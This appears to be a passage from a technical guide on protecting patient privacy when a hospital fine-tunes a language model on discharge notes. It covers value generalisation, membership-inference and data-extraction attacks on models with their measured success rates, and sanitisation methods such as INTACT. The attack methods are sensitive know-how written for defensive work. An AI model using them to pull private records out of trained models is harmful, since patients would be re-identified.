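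To apply value generalisation to answers, the hospital would need a filter that finds facts about patients however the model expresses them. It would have to recognise that "the lawyer in 44227" is the woman in the note and that "she turned forty in March 2026" gives her month and year of birth. It would have to catch a drug name that implies a diagnosis, but leave 1986 unchanged in a sentence about the Chernobyl accident. Another language model could attempt this, but it would make mistakes, and the proof holds only if the filter makes none. Ippolito and colleagues expect developers to keep patching such filters as people find new ways around them, because nobody can list in advance all the ways of restating a memorised passage.

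Even a filter that never missed a fact could leak information through its behaviour. Suppose it coarsens a birth date only when the date matches a real patient's note. An outsider who gets the model to repeat a guessed date can then tell whether the guess was right by checking whether the filter coarsens it. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and Carlini, 2023) demonstrated this kind of attack on systems that stop a model from repeating its training data. The attack could recover private cryptographic keys from the training set even if the model had not memorised them, because the filter needed access to the keys to block them and its behaviour revealed them.

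As with the engineers who were generalised to "professional" along with the lawyers, the hospital has to coarsen every birth date in every answer, whether or not it belongs to a patient. This filter works without the notes, so the changes it makes cannot reveal what is in them. However, the model can no longer give an exact birth date, even one that the user has just typed in.

### Rounding or withholding scores

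Coarsening the scores is meant to hinder membership inference, which often relies on a model being unusually confident about its training data. It leaves the answers unchanged, so a model can still write out a memorised diagnosis. Coarsening takes almost no effort, and the hospital can do it at any time as long as it runs the model itself.

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) tested the idea on a small neural network that sorted records of Texas hospital stays into 100 classes. Half of the test records came from the training data, so an attacker who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time.

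| Defence | Attack accuracy | Network's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 55% |
| Scores for the top three classes only | 83% | 55% |
| Scores rounded to one decimal place | 81% | 55% |
| Top class with no score | 73% | 55% |
| Penalty on large weights during training | 66% | 56% |
| Stronger penalty during training | 52% | 35% |

Rounding the scores hardly helped against the attack. Removing them helped more, but less than a moderate change to training that discouraged the network from fitting individual records too closely. The strongest version of that change nearly defeated the attack, but made the network perform much worse.

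*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) then showed how to infer membership without confidence scores. The attack makes small random changes to a record and checks whether the predicted class changes. Predictions for records in the training data tend to withstand more of these changes, so an attacker can use this stability in place of a confidence score.

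MemGuard is a defence that alters the scores but never the top class. On the Texas data, it cut the accuracy of a score-based attack from 84% to 50%, the level of random guessing. An attack that doesn't use scores was right 80.3% of the time with or without MemGuard. Even the trivial rule of labelling a record a non-member whenever the network misclassifies it reached 73.9%. A defence that pushes an attack's accuracy below that of the trivial rule has probably defeated only that particular attack.

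Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt that limiting each user's queries is a good defence, because an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts. The Texas attack used 10,000 queries, but in their tests on images, fewer than 100 were enough to beat the trivial rule by four percentage points.

### Attacks that need only the generated text

These experiments used classifiers, which return one label at a time. A language model returns whole sentences, and anyone can query it repeatedly. Suppose a model that has memorised the woman's note gives her birth year, 1986, a probability of 0.9, while a model that was not trained on the note gives it a probability of 1 in 80. If an outsider has each model complete the sentence 100 times, the first will produce "1986" about 90 times and the second about once. The outsider can therefore estimate the score by counting, even though the hospital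 has withheld it.

Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, turned this into a general method of membership inference, the N-Gram Coverage Attack. It gives the model the first half of the text in question and collects many attempts at the second half, 50 or 100 in the main experiments. It then measures how much of the true ending each attempt reproduces:

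coverage = tokens of the true ending that lie in a matching run of at least L tokens ÷ all tokens of the true ending

Suppose the ending has 40 tokens and the minimum match length, L, is 5. An attempt that shares one run of 12 tokens and another of 8 with the ending has a coverage of 50%. Matches shorter than L don't count, since common phrases would produce them anyway. The attack combines the coverage values from all attempts into one score, for example by taking the highest, and classifies the text as part of the training data if that score exceeds a cutoff.

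Hallinan and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is again no better than guessing. The table compares their coverage measure with a simple attack that uses the model's probabilities. The TÜLU models are Llama models fine-tuned on a known set of instructions and responses.

| Model and test | Generated text only | Model's probabilities |
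|---|---|---|
| TÜLU 7B, fine-tuning data | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| TÜLU 65B, fine-tuning data | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, Wikipedia articles from different periods | 0.83 | unavailable |
| GPT-4o, old and new versions of the same articles | 0.55 | unavailable |

The TÜLU results are the closest to the hospital's case because they concern fine-tuning. Withholding the probabilities weakened the attack somewhat, but it was still fairly effective. However, the non-members came from collections that the developers had left out of the training mix, so some of the apparent success may reflect differences between collections. Such an effect can be large. In the GPT-4o results, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.55 when members and non-members were versions of the same articles.

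Hallinan and colleagues concluded that newer models were becoming harder to attack, but a later method has done better. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) estimate word probabilities from text alone and report an average true-positive rate of 42% at a false-positive rate of 5% on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku. If an attack performed equally well on all 500,000 residents of the hospital's region, it would flag 2,100 of the 5,000 patients along with 24,750 other people. Only about one flag in 13 would be right, which is poor for a search of the whole region. The attack is more worrying when used by someone who already has good reason to suspect that a particular neighbour was a patient.

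### Matching the release point to the deployment

Before training, the hospital should coarsen any values in the notes that must stay secret from the model's users. Controls on answers and scores can make attacks slower or less reliable, but they cannot remove precise values from the weights.

If the tool is internal, the hospital can also train the model on coarse notes and keep the precise values in a database, which the drafting software queries when an authorised doctor needs them. Inference control works much better in the database, because the fields have known values and the hospital can record what each member of staff has seen. If the hospital has already trained on precise notes and cannot retrain yet, it should keep the model internal and limit access to staff who are allowed to read all of those notes.

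| Deployment | What an attacker can observe | Where to coarsen | Further controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Weights, exact scores and unlimited answers | Notes before training | None that the hospital can enforce after publication |
| Public interface | Answers through any number of accounts, and scores if the interface returns them | Notes before training | Coarsen the same kinds of value in every answer, withhold scores, and assume that users share what they learn |
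| Internal tool | Answers to known staff, whose requests the hospital can log | Notes before training, unless every user may read the originals | Keep precise values in a database with inference control |

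## Generalising records and free text before training

Before it trains the letter-drafting model, the hospital has to generalise the personal values in its 5,000 discharge notes. It starts by listing what it wants to keep secret and what outsiders probably know already. Next it finds the direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers in the notes, builds a generalisation hierarchy for each kind of value, and decides how far up each hierarchy to go. It then applies the same replacements to every note and checks the resulting text.

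Generalising values is fairly routine for a table, where each fact is in a labelled column. Discharge notes are mostly free text, and the hospital will probably make most of its mistakes there.

### Listing secrets and finding identifiers

The list of secrets should include the woman's diagnosis and anything that implies it, such as the drug agalsidase. It should also cover other people in the note. Fabry disease is inherited, so a sentence about her father's early kidney failure may reveal his diagnosis as well as hers.

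To estimate what outsiders know, the hospital can use the "motivated intruder test" of the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. According to Boyes Turner's *Data anonymisation*, the test assumes a reasonably competent person who can use the internet and question people who know the patient. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) write in *RAT-Bench* that the regulator now also expects organisations to consider what an intruder could do with a language model.

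The hospital can write down what each likely intruder knows. A neighbour knows the woman's age, street and job. Her employer knows when she was on sick leave, which makes the admission date a quasi-identifier. Taylor Wessing's *New ICO guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* relays the regulator's example of medical records without names or addresses, where dates and places of treatment, types of treatment and approximate ages may still be enough to identify someone. Approximate ages are already generalised, so a field can still be a quasi-identifier after it is coarsened.

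The hospital can find the identifiers in a table by going through the columns, but in free text it needs software to mark each name, date and place, and such software can fail badly on unfamiliar notes. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a detector trained on one collection of clinical notes. It found 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. If the 5,000 notes mention patients by name 20,000 times, a tool that finds 97% of the mentions leaves 600 in the training data, and one that finds 39% leaves 12,200. The hospital therefore has to test any detector on a sample of its own notes that staff have marked by hand.

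### Setting the level in a table

Suppose the hospital first prepares only the structured fields at the top of each note. It uses eight age bands, two sexes and 20 areas, which make 8 × 2 × 20 = 320 possible combinations, or cells. With 5,000 patients, each cell holds about 16 people on average. If the hospital adds a field with 50 possible diagnoses, there are 16,000 cells, more than three for every patient.

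If patients were spread evenly at random over c cells, the chance that a given one of n patients would be alone in a cell is:

(1 − 1/c)ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ e^(−n/c)

For 5,000 patients and 16,000 cells this is about 73%. The table shows how different choices change it.

| Fields in the record | Cells | Average patients per cell | Patients alone in their cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 age bands, sex, 20 areas | 320 | 15.6 | almost none |
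| The same, with 50 diagnoses | 16,000 | 0.3 | 73% |
| The same, with diagnoses in 5 groups | 1,600 | 3.1 | 4% |
| 4 age bands, sex, 5 areas, 5 groups of diagnoses | 200 | 25 | almost none |
| 4 age bands, sex, 50 diagnoses, no area | 400 | 12.5 | almost none |

The last two rows provide similar crowding but suit different purposes. A model that drafts discharge letters needs to learn much more about diagnoses than about districts, so the hospital should give up detail about the district first. For a model that plans ambulance routes, it should give up detail about the diagnosis first.

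An average cell size can hide much smaller cells. If each of the 5,000 patients were equally likely to fall into any of the 320 cells, about 135 patients would still end up in cells of fewer than ten people by chance. Real patients are spread much less evenly. The woman may be the only patient with Fabry disease, and if so, her exact diagnosis singles her out no matter how few other fields the record contains. The hospital therefore has to check the size of the smallest real group, as k-anonymity requires, and move rare diagnoses under a broader heading.

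The hospital can do this by trying every combination of levels. If age has four possible levels of detail, area three and diagnosis three, there are only 36 combinations, and a computer can find the smallest group under each in seconds. The hospital then picks the most useful combination that meets its target. Since a choice based on the real counts reveals a little about them, a cautious hospital would set the levels using an earlier year's patients and then check that they work for this year's. It also has to stop generalising before the data lose their value. *VeriX-Anon* (2026) gives the example of patients aged 25, 27 and 63 who all become "0–100", which is private but useless for analysis.

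Whether to count the diagnosis as a quasi-identifier depends on who might know it. If the woman has told a colleague, that colleague can use it to find her record and read the rest. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, warns in draft guidelines that re-identification is more likely to succeed when records contain many attributes in fine detail (EDPB, 2026). The board proposes three criteria for anonymisation, which McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* summarises. No unique combination of attributes should single out one person, nobody should be able to link the data to another dataset about the same person, and the data should allow no specific and meaningful inference about anyone. The 16,000-cell version clearly fails the first. Under the draft, a failure calls for further analysis and does not automatically mean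 that the data are personal.

### Using the same bands everywhere

Overlapping bands can narrow a value within a single note, just as they can across models trained in different years. Suppose the woman was 39 when she went into hospital. The form at the top of her note gives her age as "30–39", but a doctor has pasted in a referral letter from a clinic whose software gives it as "35–44". Together, the two bands show that she was between 35 and 39.

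Different fields can narrow each other in the same way. A woman aged 35–39 during 2025 was born between 1985 and 1990. If the note also gives her decade of birth as the 1980s, the reader can rule out 1990.

Using a single generalisation hierarchy for each kind of fact prevents overlaps like the one between 30–39 and 35–44. In such a hierarchy, two values either have nothing in common or one contains the other, so combining them never produces a narrower band than those already in the text. The hospital should also derive age, year of birth and length of illness from one stored date, and keep the replacements in one table that every department's software uses.

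Mixing levels of detail can reveal information in a subtler way. Software for k-anonymity often preserves detail by using narrow bands where enough patients fit and wider bands for everyone else. Suppose it requires groups of at least ten, tries five-year bands first, and publishes a group of 12 patients aged "30–39". A reader who knows the procedure can deduce that at most nine are aged 30–34, because ten would have formed their own group. The same holds for 35–39, so each half of the band must contain at least three patients.

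Chhillar, Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Anonymizing Clinical Data*, turned this kind of reasoning into an attack on ARX, a widely used open-source anonymisation tool. They wrote each deduction as a constraint and had a computer list every set of original records that satisfied them all. The attack used no outside information about the patients. On data from free community clinics and a US healthcare database, they found groups in which the attack reduced the number of possible original records by a factor of 7 to 39,000 on average. ARX's developers added a warning to their documentation in August 2025. The attack targets only the setting that mixes levels, so the hospital can avoid it by using one level per field for all patients, although this loses some detail.

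### Coarsening free text with INTACT

A hierarchy drawn up in advance works for ages, postcodes and common diagnoses, but it will not contain the village choir a woman sings in or the charity that paid for her wheelchair. Existing knowledge bases do not help much, since they include few such names and their categories are often unreliable as generalisations.

*Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues, 2024) presents INTACT, a method for generalising values in free text. It needs a document in which someone has already marked every revealing phrase, or span, and labelled its type, such as "location" or "organisation". INTACT uses a language model to build a small hierarchy for each phrase as it comes up.

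INTACT replaces names and reference numbers with numbered placeholders, so a reader can still tell that two sentences concern the same person. It handles standard dates by rule, for example turning a full date into a month and year. For every other span, it shows the model the sentence and asks for five broader replacements, ordered from most to least specific. For "Catholic", the list in the paper runs from "Christian" to "believer in a particular faith".

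The software then tests whether the model can guess the original words from the edited document. It starts by replacing every span with its most specific candidate. For each span in order, it gives the model the whole edited document with one candidate in that span's place and asks for five guesses at the original words. A guess counts as correct if it shares a significant word with the original or, for a named entity, a run of four letters, so "Turkish" would count as a correct guess for "Turkey". Guesses at dates must match exactly.

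INTACT keeps the most specific candidate that survives all five guesses. In the paper's example, the model could not recover "Catholic" from "monotheist", so "monotheist" was a safe replacement. If none of the five candidates survives, INTACT uses the type label instead. It reuses the chosen replacement wherever the same entity appears again in the document.

Using the whole document for the attack is a considerable strength, because the model can use a revealing term, such as agalsidase, that appears two pages later. Undecided spans are still in their most specific form, so the model usually has at least as many clues during the test as a reader of the finished text.

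Pilán and colleagues tested INTACT on 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, in which law students had marked the revealing spans. The software chose the first candidate for 53% of spans and fell back on the type label for about 22%. To measure re-identification risk, they trained a classifier on other passages from the judgments and had it match each edited document to a person. The risk was less than one percentage point higher with INTACT than with deletion.

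They also compared several kinds of replacement on a subset of 127 documents. To measure usefulness, they grouped the documents by topic before and after editing and calculated how similar the groupings were, with 100% meaning identical.

| Replacement | Similarity of groupings | People re-identified, out of 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 30% | 14 |
| Type label (placeholder) | 64% | 17 |
| Fictional substitute | 66% | 15 |
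| INTACT with Mistral 7B | 80% | 16 |
| INTACT with Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 17 |
| Most specific candidate every time | 90% | 18 |

INTACT preserved far more than deletion did, but led to two or three more re-identifications. This small difference does not show that the edited documents were safe, because the classifier still matched 14 people after the researchers had deleted every marked span. The remaining text must have contained clues. The classifier was also a small model with limited background material, and it could not search the web.

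Some of INTACT's weaknesses matter more for a hospital than for a court. Its results depend on perfect detection, because people marked the spans, and a name that a detector misses never reaches the attack stage. The level of generalisation it picks also depends on the true value, which breaks the rule Biskup and colleagues used to keep the choice of replacement from leaking information. If the model would never guess "Lutheran" from "Christian", INTACT would generalise "Lutheran" only as far as "Christian", and a reader who knows this can conclude that someone described as a "monotheist" is not a Lutheran. Pilán and colleagues offer no guarantee in advance and say that users still have to test the edited text.

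INTACT is also slow. Generating candidates for the 127 documents took about three hours on one graphics card, and the attacks took 15 to 20 times as long. At that rate, 5,000 documents of similar length would take roughly 80 to 100 days on the same card. A sensible compromise is to use fixed hierarchies for the facts that occur in every note, which is faster and keeps the bands consistent, and to reserve INTACT for unusual phrases.

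### Counting the people who fit a description

INTACT checks whether a reader can recover each value, but a set of individually safe values may still describe only one person. In a table, the hospital can check for this by counting the records that share those values. This is harder in free text because, as *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) points out, the facts come in no fixed format and depend on one another.

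BRANCH, a method from Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, has a language model estimate the number instead. It picks out the personal facts in a text, puts them in a convenient order and estimates how common each one is among people who share the relevant earlier ones:

k = n × P(fact 1) × P(fact 2 | fact 1) × P(fact 3 | facts 1 and 2) × …

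Here n is the size of the population. Suppose the hospital's region has 500,000 residents, half of them female, and 14% of the women were born in the 1980s. If 35% of that group are professionals and one in 1,000 has an inherited metabolic disorder, about 12 people fit the woman's generalised description. Using the share of professionals in the whole population, say 20%, would give only seven, because the whole population includes children and pensioners.

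BRANCH's estimates were within a factor of five of human annotators' estimates for 73% of the test documents, so an estimate of 12 could easily mean two people or 60. The test also gave the model a correct list of the facts in each text, which a hospital would not have. The method is useful for finding the riskiest notes, but too imprecise to certify that a note's description fits at least ten people.

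### What readers can infer from context

Suppose a hospital has changed a patient's birth date to "1980s" throughout her record, but a note still says she left school at 18 in the summer of the Athens Olympics. Those games took place in 2004, so she was born in 1985 or 1986. The sentence contains no date, so a detector that looks for dates will miss it.

To test whether masking prevents this kind of attribute inference, Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit profiles in their study through a commercial Microsoft tool that replaced every place, age, organisation and number it detected with an asterisk. They then asked GPT-4 to infer the facts again, and its accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Masking works best on facts that people state outright. Across all the attributes they tested, accuracy fell from 85% to 44% for the facts that human labellers had found easiest to infer, but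 only from 69% to 62% for the hardest.

Newer tools and tests give similar results. Krčo and colleagues generated texts such as doctor–patient conversations about 100 invented people, whose ages, jobs and other attributes came from US census records. They ran 12 anonymisation tools on the texts, most of which mask what they detect, and had GPT-4.1 infer the attributes from the anonymised versions. They counted a person as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered a direct identifier, or if the attributes it inferred correctly gave it more than a one in five chance of picking that person out of the US population.

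| Treatment of the text | Facts stated plainly | Facts written in unusual ways | Facts only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Average of the 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Repeated rewriting, with a full list of attributes to hide | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Repeated rewriting, with a third of the list | 44% | 64% | 22% |

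A hospital should expect lower rates than these for its average patient, since Krčo and colleagues chose combinations of attributes that made people easy to identify. The comparison between the last two rows is more generally useful. Both rows show results for the same software, which rewrites a text until a language model can no longer infer the listed attributes. When facts were stated plainly, the software left 2% of people identifiable if it had all 15 attributes and 44% if it had only five. The time the hospital spends listing quasi-identifiers may therefore matter more than its choice of tool.

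A detector can score well and still leave text from which an attacker can infer personal facts. In *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured what an attacker could still infer about every person in a document. On 144 court judgments, one detector replaced 99.7% of the direct identifiers with placeholders, but only 33% of the personal facts counted as protected because a language model could infer so many of them from the remaining text.

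People other than the main subject were often less well protected. When Oh and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite the judgments to protect the applicant, 47% of the applicant's facts were safe, compared with 36% of the facts about everyone in the document. The pattern reversed in short online posts, where hiding the author's circumstances tended to hide the family's too. Discharge notes are probably more like the judgments, since they describe relatives and carers separately.

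An intruder can also use web searches to identify people. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) studied 53 interviews, from a collection of 1,250, that an AI agent with web search had already linked to particular people. After Presidio, another Microsoft tool, had replaced the names and other standard identifiers, agents could still identify between 26 and 40 of the 53, depending on the model. The researchers' own system, AURA, searches the web to learn which details identify a person, then rewrites those passages. It left between zero and seven people identifiable. When AURA worked only from a fixed list of eight attributes, the range was three to 14.

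AURA's rewrites kept 72% to 76% of the linked facts that a researcher might want from the interviews, compared with 96% for Presidio. AURA's replacements are often broader descriptions, but the method does not guarantee that they are true, so its results are only indirect evidence about value generalisation. A hospital that copied the approach would also have to keep patients' details out of the search queries.

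### True but vague, or precise but false

Because truthful text reveals so much, the hospital might prefer to replace the facts with invented details. In the comparison by Pilán and colleagues, fictional substitutes led to 15 re-identifications and INTACT to 16 or 17, so any privacy advantage was small. But human raters judged 93% of INTACT's replacements truthful, compared with only 20% of the fictional ones. For example, the software that invented the substitutes changed applicants' nationalities from Turkish, Polish and British to Brazilian, Canadian and Mexican.

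Training a model on text with false values teaches it the errors. If a hospital replaced "Fabry disease" with "asthma" in its records but left the treatment unchanged, the model would learn that doctors prescribe agalsidase for asthma. Randomly changing patients' ages would make the model less accurate about which diseases affect older people. Coarse values leave gaps in the model's knowledge without teaching it errors.

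INTACT has a different fault. About 15% of its replacements were true but just as specific as the original. For "unemployed", the model generated "out of work", "jobless" and three more phrases with the same meaning. A reviewer has to look for these, because the text reads well and every statement in it is correct.

The choice of method also depends on how visible the editing is. Pilán and colleagues warn that black bars and placeholders show that a document is sensitive and may attract attackers. Placeholders also make the detector's misses easy to spot, since any name left among them is almost certainly real. A generalised phrase such as "a professional in her thirties" hides the editing because it reads like ordinary prose. Fictional names also hide it and make a missed real name harder to spot, but an invented name might belong to a real person.

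For discharge letters, the hospital would probably do best to replace names and patient numbers with placeholders, and ages, places, jobs and diagnoses with broader values that are still true. Fictional values are suitable only for facts the model has nothing to learn from, such as telephone numbers.

### Checking the finished notes

The hospital has an advantage over any outside attacker because it knows each patient's real details. Software can search each finished note for that patient's name, birth date, postcode and employer, in every format that staff are likely to use. It can also look for overlapping bands and recount the smallest group. These checks are quick enough to run on all 5,000 notes.

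Finding clues that the context still gives away requires an attack on the finished notes. The hospital can give a language model a sample of them, ask it to infer each secret and compare the answers with the originals. The hospital may have to run the model on its own computers, since *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* reports that contracts and hospital policies often forbid sending notes to outside services. The attack is then limited to models the hospital can run itself, and an intruder may have a better one.

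Oh and colleagues give an attacker half a point for a partly correct answer, such as "California" for someone who lives in Los Angeles. Under that rule, an attacker would earn half a point for copying "California" from a correctly generalised note. The hospital should therefore count separately how often the attacker recovers the precise value and how often it only repeats the generalised one.

Finally, people should read some of the notes to look for leaks and confirm that the replacements are true. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen notes and find no leak, the real rate could still be as high as 1%, or 50 of the 5,000 notes. If they find a leak such as the sentence about the Athens Olympics, the hospital should add school-leaving years to its list of quasi-identifiers and process all the notes again, rather than correct only that note.

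## How much coarser training data reduces extraction

Once the 5,000 notes give only the decade of each patient's birth, the letter-drafting model cannot memorise the woman's exact birth date from them. An outsider can still guess the date, and knowing the decade makes guessing easier.

### What a ten-year band gives away

Suppose the attacker knows only that the woman is under 80 and treats every birth date as equally likely. That leaves about 80 × 365 = 29,200 dates. Information of this kind is measured in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities:

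log₂ 29,200 ≈ 14.8 bits

A ten-year band is one of eight, so it carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. The model never learned the other 11.8 bits from the notes.

| Precision in the notes | Possible values | Bits the notes can teach | Bits withheld | Chance of guessing the exact date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact date | 29,200 | 14.8 | 0 | certain |
| Month and year | 960 | 9.9 | 4.9 | 1 in 30 |
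| Year | 80 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 1 in 365 |
| Ten-year band | 8 | 3.0 | 11.8 | 1 in 3,650 |
| No date | 1 | 0 | 14.8 | 1 in 29,200 |

How much information generalisation withholds depends heavily on the level chosen. Replacing a full date with the month and year, as INTACT does, withholds less than half as much as replacing it with a ten-year band.

The numbers also depend on what the attacker already knows. For a neighbour who knows that the woman was 39 on the day she went into hospital, only 365 birth dates are possible, which leaves 8.5 bits of uncertainty. The neighbour learns nothing new from the band, but could have learned all 8.5 bits from a model trained on exact dates.

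This arithmetic covers one field in one source. An attacker may still extract precise values that the detector missed, rare facts that nobody thought to coarsen, facts that the base model learned earlier, and the coarse values themselves. The most detailed measurements are of rare facts.

### Rare facts that are not identifiers

Zhao and colleagues added 100 canaries to their 5,000 synthetic patient records. Each canary had a made-up identity and a realistic medical history, and ended with an invented drug name such as "Mabsartinib". They split the canaries into five groups of 20 and included each group a different number of times (1, 4, 16, 32 or 64), which brought the training set to 7,340 records. They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-20b, in six ways.

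To measure leakage, they gave each model a canary's record up to the drug name. They ranked the true name against 6,300 other invented names by the probability the model gave each one, and converted the rank into a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂ 6,301 − log₂ rank

A true name in first place scores 12.6 bits, and random ranking gives an average of about 1.4.

| Training | Qwen3.5-4B: exposure | True name ranked first | gpt-oss-20b: exposure | True name ranked first |
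|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.49 | 0% | 1.39 | 0% |
| Original records | 12.22 | 86% | 10.98 | 73% |
| Identifiers replaced with placeholders | 12.16 | 87% | 10.76 | 68% |
| A quarter of tokens left out of the loss | 10.38 | 53% | 8.90 | 37% |
| Records paraphrased by GPT-5.5 | 6.86 | 12% | 4.46 | 4% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-5.5, rare details replaced | 2.21 | 5% | 1.71 | 1% |
| Noise added during training | 1.74 | 0% | 1.56 | 0% |

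Placeholders did little to stop Qwen3.5-4B from writing drug names that were repeated often in its training data. Training on records with placeholders instead of the original records lowered its chance of writing a name repeated 64 times from 99% to 94%, and a name seen in one record from 16% to 7%. The larger model needed more repetition. After training on the original records, its chance of writing a name was about 1 in 37,000 if it had seen the name once, and 69% if the name was repeated 64 times.

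The filter replaces names, addresses and similar identifiers with placeholders, but it leaves drug names unchanged. Value generalisation would also leave them unchanged if the hospital applied it only to dates and postcodes. The model would probably memorise "agalsidase", and with it the woman's diagnosis, about as readily as before.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) help explain in *TRAP* why such facts are so vulnerable. They created files on fictional job applicants and trained models to give each applicant's "portal number", which a hidden rule computed from other details in the file. When the rule was easy, the models learned it and had memorised almost nothing by the point where a careful developer would stop training. When the rule was too hard to learn, the models could reduce the loss further only by linking each number to the applicant's name and ID. Stopping early removed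 much of the memorisation, but it helped least with rare, hard-to-predict details in otherwise predictable text.

Replacing the name of an unusual drug in a routine discharge note with "an enzyme treatment" would leave the model less to memorise, but coarsening everything around the drug name might make privacy slightly worse. In one comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the model trained with placeholders ranked lower for privacy than the model trained on the original records. They suggest that uniform placeholders may make the remaining text easier to learn, though the pattern was not consistent.

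### Rewriting that replaces rare details

The rewriting results in the table are much more encouraging, but the more careful instruction called for replacing rare details with fictional ones, not broader ones. In the paper's example, Mabsartinib became imatinib, a real cancer drug that the patient never took. Value generalisation would have used a true description, such as "another prescription medicine".

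Rewording alone also produced part of the improvement. The plain paraphrases were meant to preserve every medical fact, and the published examples keep the patient's name, birth date and invented drug. Yet exposure in Qwen3.5-4B fell from 12.22 to 6.86 bits. The attack's prompt used the original wording, which no longer matched the training text, and each repeated record had its own paraphrase. An attacker who tried other wordings might recover some of those bits. The further fall to 2.21 bits is better evidence of protection, because it came with the instruction to replace the rare details.

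Even then, a few canaries leaked. Of the 20 that appeared 16 times, one had a 0.5% chance of coming out of Qwen3.5-4B, while the next most exposed had a chance of about one in 100 billion. An average over all patients can therefore look excellent while one remains exposed. The rewriting model also mattered. When Qwen3.5-4B did the rewriting instead of GPT-5.5, the careful instruction left an exposure of 6.94 bits.

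Some of the careful rewrites contained true, broader values. In one record, the rewrite replaced "has a criminal record" with "history of legal involvement" and removed a contraceptive's brand name. But it also changed the patient's heart bypass into a different procedure. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the true replacements from that of the false ones.

A variant based on summaries comes closest to coarsening. The rewriting model first condensed each record to a few sentences, which turned long lists of drugs into phrases such as "oral contraceptives". It then expanded the summary into a full record, inventing whatever was missing. This did not consistently improve privacy over careful rewriting alone, and the trained models were generally about as capable or slightly less so. Because the expansion step added invented precise values, the result is only weak evidence about training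 on coarse text.

Careful rewriting reduced performance only slightly on the study's own tests, which measured how well the models predicted unseen records and the last drug in each. Those tests might not detect that a model had learned a false link between a disease and a treatment.

Zhao and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.6-sol, to compare the original and rewritten records before training. Its privacy ratings correlated strongly with the leakage they later measured (0.89), but versions it rated higher for quality tended to produce less capable models (−0.64). A hospital could use such ratings to choose between edited versions of its notes, but not to predict how useful the trained model will be.

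### Precise values that the detector missed

In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare facilities. They concluded that replacing identifiers with a mask reduces leakage but does not prevent it. One reason was that software misses some identifiers. In results they cite on clinical text, it found 97% of names but only 80% of care unit numbers.

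Attackers differ in what they know about the training data. One who knows nothing can only collect whatever personal details the model produces. Another has the masked text and tries to fill in the gap, and a third also has a list of candidates. Value generalisation can supply that list. If most of a patient's notes say "postcode beginning with 44" but one still contains the full postcode, the attacker only needs to test postcodes beginning with 44 to see which one the model rates most likely.

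Detection is still uneven. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, ran Presidio on medical and legal conversations. It found every email address but only 53% to 62% of locations, depending on whether a location labelled as something else counts as found. It also found every date, but only 13% of the items it marked as dates were dates. The rest included drug quantities and postal codes. If the hospital's software made that mistake, it might replace a dose with a decade, making the note false as well as vague. Zhao and colleagues' filter made the opposite mistake in their sample record, where it removed the name and address but left the full date of birth.

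How much a missed value matters depends partly on how often it appears. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to a set of 75,000 training examples and repeated them between 1 and 50 times. They gave each model the text that came before each value. The lowest tested frequency at which a model revealed at least half the values was 10 repetitions for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and 50 for Gemma 3 1B. VaultGemma 1B, which Google had built with a privacy guarantee for its original training data, revealed fewer than half at every frequency tested.

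A detector that misses some copies may therefore still help. If a phone number appears 20 times and the software independently misses one copy in ten, about two copies remain. But the misses may not be independent. If a clinic always writes its patients' phone numbers in an unusual format, the software may miss all 20.

No number of copies is safe in general. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, one copy was enough for Qwen3.5-4B to produce a drug name 16% of the time. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, was 20 times that used by Noor and colleagues. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that higher learning rates increase memorisation, but the experiments also differed in the models, the data and the kind of secret, so the learning rate may not explain all of the difference in results.

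### How removing some values affects the others

If a hospital coarsens only the notes of patients who ask for it, or only those that leaked in a test, it can expose other people, as Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They inserted real email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, once each, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They tried to extract the addresses with 25,000 prompts, removed the extracted ones from the training text, and trained again from the same starting model.

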